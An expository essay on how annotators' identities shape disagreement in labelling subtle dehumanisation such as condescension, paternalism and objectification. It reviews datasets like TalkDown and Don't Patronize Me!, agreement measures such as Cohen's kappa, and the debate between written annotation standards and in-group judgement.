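# Annotator identity and disagreement in judging subtle dehumanisation

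## Subtle dehumanisation and how a text gets its label

Dehumanisation is the denial of full humanness to a person or a group. Its best-known form is propaganda that likens a people to rats or insects. Subtle dehumanisation is language that denies people full agency, competence or individuality without open insult or comparison to animals, by talking down to them, deciding for them, or treating them as a body or a tool. Computer scientists who want software to recognise such language need examples labelled by annotators, people who read a text and record a judgement about it. Annotators often disagree, and some of the disagreement may depend on who they are. For example, a retired nurse whom receptionists call "sweetie" may find a sentence condescending when a 20-year-old student does not.

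### Two ways of denying humanness

Psychologists had mostly studied dehumanisation in connection with violence, and Haslam (2006) objected in *Dehumanization* that few of them had defined "humanness". He distinguished two senses of the word. Uniquely human characteristics are those that separate people from animals, namely civility, refinement, moral sensibility and higher cognition. Human nature consists of the characteristics people consider central to being human, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and individual agency, whether or not other species share them. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as an example of only the first sense, curiosity of only the second, and imagination of both. In three studies, Haslam and his colleagues asked participants to rate personality traits on both scales, and the two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

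In what Haslam called animalistic dehumanisation, people deny others uniquely human characteristics and see them as animal-like or, in a milder version, as childlike and irrational. This form tends to go with disgust or contempt. In what he called mechanistic dehumanisation, people deny others human nature and see them as cold, passive and interchangeable, like objects or machines. This form tends to go with indifference.

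Neither form requires conflict between groups. For this point, Haslam drew on work by the psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues, who found that people attribute more of the refined emotions they consider uniquely human to their own group than to outsiders, even when the groups are not in conflict. This holds for unpleasant refined emotions as well as pleasant ones, so simple favouritism cannot explain the result.

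### Condescension, paternalism, objectification

Those studies measured the traits people ascribe to one another. An annotator has only a text, so they need something narrower to look for.

Condescending, or patronising, language places the speaker above the person addressed or described. Wang and Potts (2019), in *TalkDown*, traced it to the speaker presuming a higher standing and the listener taking that presumption to be false. The same remark, such as "Well done, you got the change right", can therefore be friendly between friends but highly condescending from a customer to a shop clerk. Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020), who collected such language about refugees, homeless people and poor families in *Don't Patronize Me!*, noted that people generally use it unconsciously and with good intentions.

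Paternalism means treating capable adults as unable to judge or choose for themselves, for their supposed good. The entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because they believe it will benefit the other. "Mum is eighty-four, so we won't trouble her with the test results" meets all three. Benevolent sexism, the approving but limiting belief that, for instance, men should protect women, is often paternalistic. The entry also notes that people who disagree about whether an act is paternalistic may disagree about a fact or a definition, or about whether the act was legitimate. Two annotators could disagree about the test results sentence for either reason, and their labels would not show which.

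Objectification means treating a person as a body, a tool or a thing for others' use. Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, listed seven features of it:

- using a person as a tool
- treating a person as lacking self-determination
- treating a person as inert
- treating a person as interchangeable with others
- treating a person as something one may break into
- treating a person as something one can own or sell
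- disregarding a person's experience and feelings

One of Nussbaum's examples is a page in *Playboy* from April 1995 that showed an actress at a celebrity tennis tournament with her skirt hiked up, over the caption "Why We Love Tennis". The caption contains no insult, but Nussbaum reads it as turning a skilled player into a body for male use. She declined to say how many of the features on her list amount to objectification, and she held that some are harmless in some contexts, so an annotator who uses the list still has to decide where to set the threshold.

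The harm need not come from any single caption. In *Objectification Theory*, Fredrickson and Roberts (1997) proposed that a culture that objectifies women's bodies teaches girls and women to see themselves as an observer would, and that habitually monitoring their own bodies brings shame and anxiety.

Condescension, objectification and paternalism correspond only roughly to the animalistic and mechanistic forms of dehumanisation. Haslam cited earlier work that counts condescension (patronising others as inferior, irrational and childlike) among the milder ways of excluding people from moral concern. This is close to the animalistic form. He saw clear parallels between objectification and the mechanistic form. Paternalism seems to share features with both, since it involves doubting a person's reason and overriding their agency.

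### Why word lists miss them

The simplest detector is a list of words. It fails on the examples above because their words ("well done", "trouble her", "love") are pleasant. It also wrongly flags sentences that reject a dehumanising comparison, such as "Women. Aren't. Animals.", from the annotation guidelines in *Beyond the Explicit* (Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues, 2025).

Test results support this, although the texts tested were far blunter than a tennis caption. Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, labelled 918 passages that people had written for political forums and film subtitles, and included overt dehumanisation in their count. A baseline that combined keywords with a measure of negative tone caught 75 per cent of the dehumanising passages, but 76 per cent of the passages it flagged were not dehumanising. Saffari, Shafiei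 and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech*, tested four detectors built from word lists on human-written entries, half of them dehumanising and many of those comparing people to vermin. Accuracy was between 48 and 54 per cent, about chance. The detector most relevant to subtle cases looked for verbs of low agency, such as "suffer" and "obey". Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms, was 18. The best language model in the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 86 when the researchers counted only its answers of "blatant" as positive, and 75 when they also counted "subtle".

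Classifiers that learn from examples of toxic language do better than lists. Assenmacher and colleagues found that standard toxicity classifiers did reasonably well on animal comparisons with strongly negative wording, but tended to fail on sentences such as a joke that the writer's dogs are Republicans because when one barks, they all bark.

Labelling is difficult partly because the evidence lies outside the sentence, in who is speaking to whom. Wang and Potts tested this by giving a classifier both a suspect passage and the text before it. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.65 to 0.68. The gain is small, perhaps because a Reddit user had already picked out the offending words in each case. The preceding text is also a poor substitute for knowing the two people's standing.

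### From a text to a label

Because lists fail to detect subtle dehumanisation, researchers ask people to label texts. Assenmacher and colleagues built their dataset by following the usual steps, and the annotators' identity can affect the result at nearly every one.

The researchers started with English and German posts written on Twitter and Reddit between 2013 and 2023. They kept posts that named a group on a prepared list, which included immigrants, women, disabled people, old people and patients, or that used pronouns such as "they" and "those". To raise the share of dehumanising posts, they turned items from psychological questionnaires into templates, for example that a given group is childish in its decisions, and searched for posts with a similar meaning. They also searched with examples from older datasets and sentences that a language model had generated. The searches produced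 about 500,000 candidates, and annotators labelled 16,000 of them. The list determines which groups the dataset can describe, and so which annotators can count as in-group, meaning members of the group that a text is about.

Identity can affect the data even earlier, when texts are collected. Wang and Potts gathered Reddit comments to which another user had replied by quoting a passage and calling it condescending, so the first person to judge each passage was the user who took offence. For further negative examples, they drew random exchanges with no condescension-related words, so a slight that nobody challenged could enter the data as "not condescending".

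Assenmacher and colleagues hired workers through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, and had three of them judge each post. Workers had to be fluent in the language, be familiar with social media and have a high school education. For the English task, they also needed a record of accepted work above 98 per cent. They did not have to belong to the groups under discussion. A panel of three will often include no one from a small group. If one worker in ten belongs to the group that a post describes, and chance alone assigns workers to posts, 73 per cent of the posts about that group get no in-group annotator and fewer than 3 per cent get two or more.

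The instructions determine how far annotators may rely on their own opinions. Assenmacher and colleagues put two kinds of question on the same screen. The first asked whether the worker perceived the post as offensive. This is descriptive annotation, which invites the annotator's own opinion. The second asked the worker to highlight any part that portrayed people as, for instance, immature, irrational, passive or interchangeable, and came with definitions and worked examples. This is prescriptive annotation, which asks annotators to apply a written rule and set their opinions aside. A rule leaves less room for identity to influence the label but doesn't remove that influence, since the annotator must still decide whether a given sentence portrays a person as passive.

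The rule also determines what the label means, and "implicit" covers more here than the word suggests. The guidelines for implicit dehumanisation include the claim that some women have no morals whatsoever, which most readers would call an open insult. Annotators found about half of the 4,000 English candidates for implicit dehumanisation offensive. Results from this dataset therefore cover many cruder texts as well as subtle dehumanisation in the sense used here.

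The researchers then merge the judgements, a step called aggregation. They usually do this by majority vote, so the answer that two of three annotators give becomes the label, which doesn't reflect the dissenting answer. When the dissenter is the only in-group annotator, the label reflects only the view of the two outsiders. Wang and Potts used Expectation–Maximization, a statistical procedure that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the answers accordingly. They inspected the resulting labels by hand and judged them slightly better than majority-vote labels. But such a procedure estimates reliability largely from how well an annotator's answers match the others', so a consistent minority reading can look like careless work.

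Finally, a developer trains a classifier on the labels. The classifier can serve as a safety filter on what users post or what a language model produces, or it can score a model's outputs. Assenmacher and colleagues trained several models, and the best reached an average F1 of 0.77 on posts held back for testing. Three of the researchers had labelled those test posts and resolved their disagreements over several rounds of discussion. The score measures how closely a model matches those three people, so their identity influences it even though crowd workers labelled the training posts.

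The datasets from Wang and Potts, Engelmann and colleagues, and Assenmacher and colleagues contain only text written by people. Saffari and colleagues used language models as detectors and did not score the models' own writing. It is uncertain whether annotators would read a chatbot's sentence as they read a person's, especially when judging condescension, which Wang and Potts say depends on the speaker's social standing.

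### Measuring agreement

Before they merge judgements, researchers usually report how far the annotators agreed. The obvious figure is the share of texts on which two annotators gave the same answer, and for a rare category it misleads. Take two annotators, A and B, who each judge 100 comments:

| | B: condescending | B: not condescending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: condescending | 5 | 5 | 10 |
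| A: not condescending | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, a raw agreement of 0.90. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator labels a tenth of the comments "condescending". If both labelled comments at random at that rate, they would agree on "condescending" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the comments and on "not condescending" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

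Almost all of the raw agreement comes from comments that neither annotator called condescending. Of the 15 comments that at least one of them called condescending, they agreed on 5. An annotator who answered "not condescending" to every comment without reading any would still match A on 90 out of 100, with a kappa of zero. If the category were common, with 45 comments that both call condescending and 45 that neither does, the same raw agreement of 0.90 would give a kappa of 0.80. High raw agreement on a rare category is therefore weak evidence that annotators understand the category in the same way.

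Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but starts from disagreement instead of agreement, and it can handle any number of annotators, missing answers and graded scales.

Agreement scores in practice are often modest. Wang and Potts reported 0.59 for condescension, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators, after removing workers who failed the training questions. For dehumanisation, Engelmann and colleagues reported an alpha of about 0.49, and their two annotators agreed on a positive label for only 55 of the 918 passages. The annotators discussed their differences after 600 passages, but agreement on the remaining 318 was hardly better. Assenmacher and colleagues obtained about 0.29 for implicit dehumanisation in English, which they attributed partly to missing context and partly to annotators' backgrounds, values and lived experience.

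An agreement statistic cannot confirm that explanation. Careless annotators could produce an alpha of 0.29, but so could careful annotators from two groups that consistently read the same sentence differently. Merging the answers removes error if the cause is carelessness, but if the groups read the sentence differently, it removes one group's answer, usually the smaller group's. Should a dataset merge its annotators' judgements into one label, or keep each of them, as perspectivism recommends? And should the judgement that counts come from annotators trained on a written definition, or from the people the text describes?

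## The case for one written standard applied by trained annotators

Suppose a social media company forbids condescension towards disabled people. Two moderators read the same post, and one removes it while the other leaves it up, because they understand the word differently. The user who posted it has no agreed definition to appeal to, and a classifier trained on both decisions gets contradictory examples. To avoid this, the company needs its moderators to share one meaning of "condescending". Supporters of prescriptive annotation conclude that someone has to write that meaning down and train annotators to use it.

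People who test language models also need a consistent standard. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) includes a test of the tone of AI-written answers, with a language model as the judge. The judge's instructions define a patronising answer as one that helps but assumes low competence, such as "This is very easy, you just need to..." If the judge applied this definition differently from one model to the next, a difference between the models' scores could come from the judge alone.

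Training matters because people easily miss a slight that contains no rude word. *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (2025) offers some evidence for this. Three experts and five crowd workers labelled Reddit comments written by people. On targeting language, which the researchers treated separately from swear words and slurs, the experts agreed with one another more (kappa 0.58) than the crowd workers did (0.36). This doesn't prove that the experts saw more, because three people with similar training may share blind spots and so agree on a comment they all misread.

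### Disagreement that comes from the instructions

Vague instructions can also cause disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguished descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a policy. They did not think either was better in itself. A researcher who wants to know how beliefs about hate speech vary should use the descriptive approach, while an engineer who has to enforce a content policy should use the prescriptive one. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive annotation for moderation systems.

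Röttger and colleagues objected to leaving the choice open. One of the eleven datasets of hate speech and abuse they reviewed had a list of criteria, but one of these was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, which annotators had to judge for themselves. Labels made that way are neither a proper survey of people's opinions nor the result of following a rule.

A written standard also makes disagreements easier to interpret. If annotators disagree while applying the same rule, either someone misapplied it or the rule is unclear, and researchers can correct either problem. They can't easily tell a real difference in belief from a careless click when annotators give their own opinions.

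To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues took 200 tweets from an older hate speech dataset, choosing only tweets on which the three original annotators had split two to one. Half of the 200 had been labelled "hateful". The researchers then assigned 60 annotators in the UK to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women, and every group labelled all 200 tweets.

Annotators in the descriptive group said whether they felt that a tweet was hateful. Those in the prescriptive group said whether it met the criteria for hate speech. They had detailed guidelines to consult and instructions to disregard their own feelings. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members. The table gives the results in Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

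| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group's result is the most useful for anyone designing a dataset, because it suggests that a one-sentence definition at the top of the task isn't enough to make annotators agree more. Its members had such a definition and answered the same question as the group with guidelines, but they agreed no more than people giving their own opinions, and they disagreed on much the same tweets.

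The detailed guidelines also did not work by pushing everyone towards a single answer. The rarer answer made up about 17 per cent of labels in the group with guidelines and about 20 per cent in the group giving opinions, based on working backwards from the kappa formula.

All of this concerns hate speech in tweets written by people. The experiment shows that annotators can learn to apply someone else's rule, but it does not show whether the rule picks out the harmful tweets. It is also only indirect evidence about condescension, where a rule that settles most cases is probably harder to write.

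One way to write such a rule is to break the vague label into smaller questions. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, using 15 reader comments from Maltese news sites. Twelve annotators judged whether each comment was hate speech under the definition in Malta's Criminal Code. Another twelve answered questions that avoided the term: whether the comment's attitude was positive, negative or neutral, whom it targeted, and how it expressed the attitude, for example through an insult, a stereotype or a suggestion. The researchers inferred a yes-or-no label from those answers. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.54 with the legal definition and 0.69 with the smaller questions.

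Fifteen comments are too few to support firm conclusions, and part of the gain may have come from the researchers' formula, which decided what counts as hate speech so that annotators in the second group did not have to. These annotators agreed least about how a comment expressed its attitude, which is the question closest to subtle dehumanisation. Conversations afterwards suggested that they lacked experience in recognising how attitudes are expressed, which supports the argument for training. But some also admitted being tempted to mark a comment as negative because they disagreed with it.

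### A written standard for condescension

*Don't Patronize Me!*, a 2020 dataset about vulnerable groups by Pérez-Almendros and colleagues, is a larger test and deals with condescension itself. It has 10,637 paragraphs from news stories that ran in 20 countries between 2010 and 2018. The researchers found them by searching for ten keywords, including "homeless", "refugee", "poor families" and "women".

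The written standard treats a paragraph as condescending if it does at least one of these things: separates "us" from "them", invites pity with flowery wording, presents the author's community as saviours, describes the other community as unable to solve its own problems, or portrays that community's members as victims, or as heroes merely because of their situation. A stark description of a terrible situation doesn't count, even if it leaves the reader sad, and neither does open hostility.

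The best argument for training annotators is that people who have never thought about this kind of language would probably see nothing wrong with the researchers' examples. The researchers include "They also have the right to love" because the author grants a right that isn't the author's to give. They include "Accepting their situation is the first step to having a normal life" because the author claims to know what other people should do, and "Refugees are wonderful people" because it credits a whole group with a virtue on account of its hardship.

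Three annotators with backgrounds in communication, media and data science labelled the paragraphs. Two scored every paragraph as 0 (not condescending), 1 (borderline) or 2 (clearly condescending), and the third acted as referee. The two gave the same score to 9,182 paragraphs, about 86 per cent. Because condescension was rare, kappa was only 0.41.

The two experts disagreed on 1,457 paragraphs. In 867 of these, one had chosen "borderline". In the other 590, one saw clear condescension and the other saw none, which is a large number for a dataset that ended up with 995 condescending paragraphs.

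The researchers also reported a kappa of 0.61 after leaving out every paragraph that either annotator had called borderline. Removing the hard cases makes the task easier and would raise agreement under almost any standard, but it leaves the 590 complete disagreements unresolved.

In a second step, the annotators marked the condescending words and sorted them into categories. Agreement was 67 per cent for praising people's hardship but 48 per cent for speaking with unearned authority. Better guidelines might not close that gap, because a paragraph cut from a news story often doesn't show who is giving any advice it contains.

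### From two scores to one label

Pérez-Almendros and colleagues did not want to lose the borderline judgements, so they combined the two scores into a scale from 0 to 4. In most cases the label is simply the sum. But 0 and 2 add up to 2, the same as two borderline scores, so the referee decided those cases. For training classifiers, the researchers then cut the scale in two:

| Scores of the two annotators | Referee | Label from 0 to 4 | Binary label |
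|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | not needed | 0 | not condescending |
| 0 and 1 | not needed | 1 | not condescending |
| 0 and 2 | not condescending | 1 | not condescending |
| 1 and 1 | not needed | 2 | condescending |
| 0 and 2 | borderline | 2 | condescending |
| 1 and 2 | not needed | 3 | condescending |
| 0 and 2 | condescending | 3 | condescending |
| 2 and 2 | not needed | 4 | condescending |

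The scale already obscures some disagreement between annotators. A 3 may mean that both saw at least a trace of condescension, or that one saw none and the referee overruled that annotator.

The binary label hides much more. It groups paragraphs that both annotators called borderline with those that both found clearly condescending, and paragraphs that one annotator had doubts about with those that neither questioned. The researchers took care to record partial disagreement, but the binary label discards it, so the classifier never receives it.

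### A comparison with Reddit

Wang and Potts got higher agreement on *TalkDown*, their dataset of human-written Reddit exchanges. Before hiring crowd workers, they had two in-house annotators score 200 examples on a five-point scale. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.61, and merging the five points into three raised it to 0.73.

This trial also led Wang and Potts to narrow the task. They dropped cases where a Reddit user had accused a person of being condescending in general ("You're so condescending") and kept only objections to particular remarks, which they considered a more objective basis for annotation. Crowd workers then practised on two training questions that came with explanations.

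Differences in the data and scoring could help explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.41, so it doesn't show that Wang and Potts had the better definition. Their annotators saw each remark next to a reply containing a word such as "condescending", so they could rely on the judgement of the user who had complained, while the news paragraphs came with no complaint. Condescension was also common in the Reddit examples (65 per cent of those that the crowd workers labelled) but rare in the news paragraphs (about 9 per cent in the final labels), and kappa tends to be lower when a category is rare. Merging five grades into three also removes disagreements between neighbouring grades, much as leaving out the borderline paragraphs did.

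### What later researchers did with the labels

Researchers who reuse a dataset also adopt its standard, and they may not apply it in the same way. *SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Perez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2022) describes a public competition in which 77 teams built classifiers with the news paragraphs. The best reached an F1 of 65.1 out of 100, compared with 49.1 for the organisers' baseline. The organisers had removed paragraphs labelled 2 from the test, so the ranking doesn't show how the systems handled the cases that most need a written standard.

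The organisers also described the threshold differently, counting labels 3 and 4 as condescending and not mentioning 2. They were probably still counting 2 as condescending, because the training data had 993 condescending paragraphs, almost the same as the 995 reported in 2020. But anyone who followed their description exactly would train on different labels.

Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, still use the dataset and do count a label of 2 as condescending. One of their examples is a business group's challenge to families with something to spare: "why not adopt poor families and help them break the cycle of poverty?" Their best classifier had an F1 of 0.53 and missed about half of the 105 condescending paragraphs set aside for testing. They built it on BERT, a small language model from 2018, so the result may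 be due as much to the model as to the labels.

In *Yeah Right!*, Reichman and Talamadupula (2025) tested GPT-4o and three other language models on TalkDown data from BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests. They define condescension as pleasant-sounding words that convey a patronising tone, yet one of their examples is "Sometimes, it's better not to reveal your stupidity publicly." Under the written standard of Pérez-Almendros and colleagues, that would probably count as an open insult, not condescension.

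Reichman and Talamadupula checked the BIG-bench data by hand and disagreed with some of the official labels. They don't say whether these labels were for condescension or for irony and sarcasm, which they also tested. They attributed the disagreement to the subjectivity of the task. A supporter of prescriptive annotation would first ask whether the researchers and the original annotators were using the same definition.

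Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect which remarks a model flags. When Reichman and Talamadupula prompted two GPT models to consider how a remark would sound aloud, the models caught about 10 per cent more of the condescending remarks, but their precision, the share of flagged remarks that were condescending, fell by about 8 per cent.

### The dispute over microaggressions

Psychologists have had a similar argument about microaggressions. In 2007 Derald Wing Sue and colleagues defined these as brief, everyday slights towards people of colour, intentional or not. The idea overlaps with condescension, and Wang and Potts cite a review of microaggression research to support their point that people often condescend without realising it.

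Scott Lilienfeld (2017), in *Microaggressions: Strong Claims, Inadequate Evidence*, objected that this definition relies too much on the recipient's perception. If a remark is a microaggression whenever the recipient perceives one, no report can be mistaken, and researchers have no independent standard for checking reports or resolving disagreements between recipients about the same remark. He thought the concept too poorly defined for use outside research, and called for a moratorium on training programmes and published lists of microaggressions until the evidence improved.

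Monnica Williams (2020) replied in *Microaggressions: Clarification, Evidence, and Impact* that a remark is a microaggression because it reinforces a racist stereotype or an unequal social norm, so the concept doesn't rest on the recipient's feelings alone. She also pointed to research in which White students who said they were more likely to make such remarks scored higher on measures of racial prejudice. This link would be hard to explain if the remarks were slights only in the minds of the people who heard them.

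Williams's reply partly supports using a written standard, since she accepts that there has to be a criterion beyond one person's reaction, and a criterion can be written into guidelines. But annotators can apply her criterion only if they recognise the stereotype, and people who have heard it all their lives may be best at recognising it.

### Whose standard it is

The main objection to a written standard is that it reflects the viewpoint of whoever wrote it. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues decided, on behalf of every refugee and homeless person in their data, what counts as talking down to them. One refugee might welcome "refugees are wonderful people" after years of hostile coverage. Another might feel more degraded by a stark description of a camp, which the standard allows. Training would not reveal either view, because it would teach annotators to apply the researchers' view, and better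 training would make them appear to agree more.

Röttger and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that choosing which belief to encode can leave out minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. They also accept that personal bias persists despite instructions, and cite a study of hate speech in which specially written prompts reduced annotators' racial bias but did not eliminate it.

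The people who write a standard may not know everything it covers. *Automatic Detection of Patronizing and Condescending Language Towards Vulnerable Communities* (2023), Pérez-Almendros's doctoral thesis, reports that only a closer look after publication showed that the dataset contained two distinct types of condescension, linguistic and thematic.

Supporters of a written standard reply that every label carries someone's viewpoint, including a majority vote among crowd workers who each gave a private opinion. A written standard at least lets outsiders read that viewpoint and dispute it. *Towards Patronizing and Condescending Language in Chinese Videos* (2024) disputed existing definitions, finding that they relied on an idea of vulnerable groups from English-speaking countries that often didn't fit China, and set out its own. The six groups in the new definition include old people, children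 and single-parent families, who were not among the ten keywords in *Don't Patronize Me!*. The definition also states that vulnerable people who describe their own unfair treatment are not being condescending.

The Chinese definition also differs in substance from the earlier one. It describes condescending remarks as falsely sympathetic and hypocritical, whereas Pérez-Almendros and colleagues stressed that the people who make them usually mean well. A sincere but pitying charity appeal could therefore count as condescending under the earlier definition but not under the Chinese one. *CPCLDetector* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025), which added 103,000 user comments to a dataset of Chinese videos, likewise classes such language as toxic speech. Because both definitions are published, anyone comparing results from the two countries can see that the labels measure different things.

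This reply works only if the standard is public. Röttger and colleagues note that a whistleblower revealed Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators in 2021. The reply also works better for some people than for others. The Chinese definition came from researchers who could build their own dataset, which someone living in a homeless shelter can't do.

Röttger and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators with varied backgrounds and experiences even when the instructions discourage personal opinion. This gives members of the groups described some influence over cases the guidelines leave open. Where the guidelines are clear, those annotators have to apply them even if they disagree with them.

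## The case for letting the people described set the label

Some researchers would ask a former refugee whether a sentence about refugees talks down to them, and use her answer as the label, instead of having her apply a written standard that she may disagree with.

Supporters of this view first argue that people who live with a form of treatment learn to recognise it from small signs, because they have met many instances of it, including mild ones. A waiter who asks a wheelchair user's companion "And what would he like?" may notice nothing odd about the question, but the wheelchair user has heard questions like it in restaurants, clinics and banks, and recognises the assumption that he can't speak for himself.

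The same people are also harmed when a label is wrong. They have to read the slights a filter misses, and a filter that is too sensitive may remove their own posts. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, cite research finding that Perspective API, a public tool that scores comments for toxicity, tended to give higher scores to comments in African American English than to other comments. The tool was also more likely to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

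Small groups are also easily outvoted. Goyal and colleagues used figures that put LGBTQ people at 4.5 per cent of the US population. If panels of five were drawn at random from that population, LGBTQ people would hold a majority on fewer than one panel in a thousand.

Researchers also often leave out the people they write about. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) reviewed studies of how autistic people interact with robots. Most of the teams did not involve autistic people at the design stage, and nearly a fifth did not include their perspectives at any stage.

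### Insight that people have to achieve

The argument comes from standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed from Marx's idea that workers are better placed than their employers to see how exploitation works. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argued that people's daily activities limit what they can understand about society, and that these limits are greatest for those at the top who never examine their own position. In an example she took from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do the cooking, cleaning and nursing, which frees men for abstract work, and those men can come to see the women's work as natural behaviour rather than labour.

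Harding advised researchers to start from the lives of marginalised people, because those lives raise questions that people at the top don't think to ask. This is a weaker claim than saying that marginalised people know the answers. She called this starting point necessary but not sufficient for objectivity, and said the answers may lie in what policymakers believe and do.

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, went further in separating standpoint theory from the idea that oppressed people automatically know better. She distinguished a person's social location, meaning their place in a hierarchy, from a standpoint, which they have to achieve by becoming critically aware of how that place affects what they and others know.

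Wylie's main example is Blanche, a Black domestic worker in Barbara Neely's crime novel *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche's white employers talk in front of her as if she were furniture, so she hears what they hide from their equals. She checks what she hears against what other domestic workers know, and she has learned to read employers' motives quickly because her living depends on it. But Wylie also noted that people in such a position can miss things. Factory workers may know exactly how managers get more work out of them without knowing why the company moved the factory to their district.

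A researcher who recruits annotators by having them tick a box for ethnicity or sexuality selects for social location. Some of those annotators may have absorbed the attitudes they are asked to judge. A woman who grew up hearing that men should protect women may read benevolent sexism as courtesy. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, argues that the point of a critical standpoint is to interpret marginalised people's beliefs in light of such distortions, not simply to accept them.

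Knowing which group an annotator belongs to still has some value, because Wylie thought social location alone could help. She gave the example of archaeology. Nearly half of those who attended the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference in 1989 disavowed any link with feminism, yet researchers in gender archaeology, most of them women, went on to challenge sexist assumptions throughout the discipline.

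Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, argue that standpoint epistemology calls for including marginalised people, not deferring to them. They reject the reading that outsiders can never understand a form of oppression and so must accept insiders' judgements about it. Habitual deference, they argue, keeps outsiders from learning to ask good questions and look for evidence. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, holds that men can achieve feminist standpoints and that white women can achieve Black feminist ones.

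If Tilton is right, a well-trained outsider could in principle label condescension as well as an insider. Standpoint theory would then support asking disabled people to write the guidelines and train the annotators at least as strongly as it supports letting only them decide the labels.

### Annotators chosen by identity

Goyal and colleagues tested whether annotators' identity affects their toxicity ratings. They used 25,500 reader comments from news sites. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. A contractor recruited three pools of US annotators aged 18 to 35, one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. Five annotators from each pool rated every comment for toxicity, defined as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. They also marked insults,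 threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity.

On average, the pools differed little. The control pool's odds of marking a comment as an identity attack were 0.905 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if an LGBTQ annotator had a 20 per cent chance of marking a comment, a control annotator would have about an 18.5 per cent chance. The African American and control pools did not differ significantly on overall toxicity, and the African American pool was slightly less likely to see insults.

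The pools differed more on individual comments than the averages show, and in both directions. On about 12 per cent of comments, the African American pool's mean toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the share was almost the same for the LGBTQ pool. Some of this is probably chance, since two control pools of five annotators each would also differ on some comments, and Goyal and colleagues don't report how often.

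The researchers put more weight on the finding that 71 per cent of the comments with large differences between the pools' averages mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those whose averages matched exactly. But they had chosen two thirds of the sample's comments because they mentioned an identity, so 71 per cent is only slightly above the rate for the whole sample.

Individual comments are better evidence for consulting the people described. One commenter sarcastically called it an oversight that a news story hadn't mentioned that the killer was black and the victims white, and added "Jus' sayin'." Every African American annotator called this toxic, and no control annotator did. The split was completely reversed for a sarcastic remark that a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist", perhaps because the African American annotators took it as an attack on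 a double standard. Four of the five control annotators also objected to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", but none of the LGBTQ annotators did. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the comments with the largest differences, so the examples don't show how common such splits are.

The researchers then trained one classifier on each pool's labels. The classifier trained on LGBTQ labels scored highest on HateCheck, a public set of hate speech tests, at 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The control pool's classifier scored 0.746 and the African American pool's scored 0.709. The LGBTQ classifier came last on a test set of news comments with ordinary crowd labels. Neither test set had labels from annotators chosen by identity. Goyal and colleagues concluded that researchers should ask which model performs best "according to whom".

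Other researchers have looked for annotators with relevant experience. Akhtar and colleagues (2021) used people targeted by hate speech as annotators, and Patton and colleagues (2019) compared community experts with graduate students. Choosing annotators for what they know is closer to Wylie's idea of an achieved standpoint than choosing them by a demographic question. But it also makes the results harder to interpret, because experts and students may also differ in training and age.

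Goyal and colleagues describe earlier work with mixed results on whether experts make better annotators. In one study, amateurs were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel content as racist or sexist. In another, a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets as sexist nearly twice as often when they used language associated with Black Americans as when they used language associated with white Americans. This suggests that experts on sexism can still make errors about race.

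### Missed and amplified harm

Goyal and colleagues compared the annotator pools without declaring any of them right. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) went further and treated in-group ratings as the correct answer.

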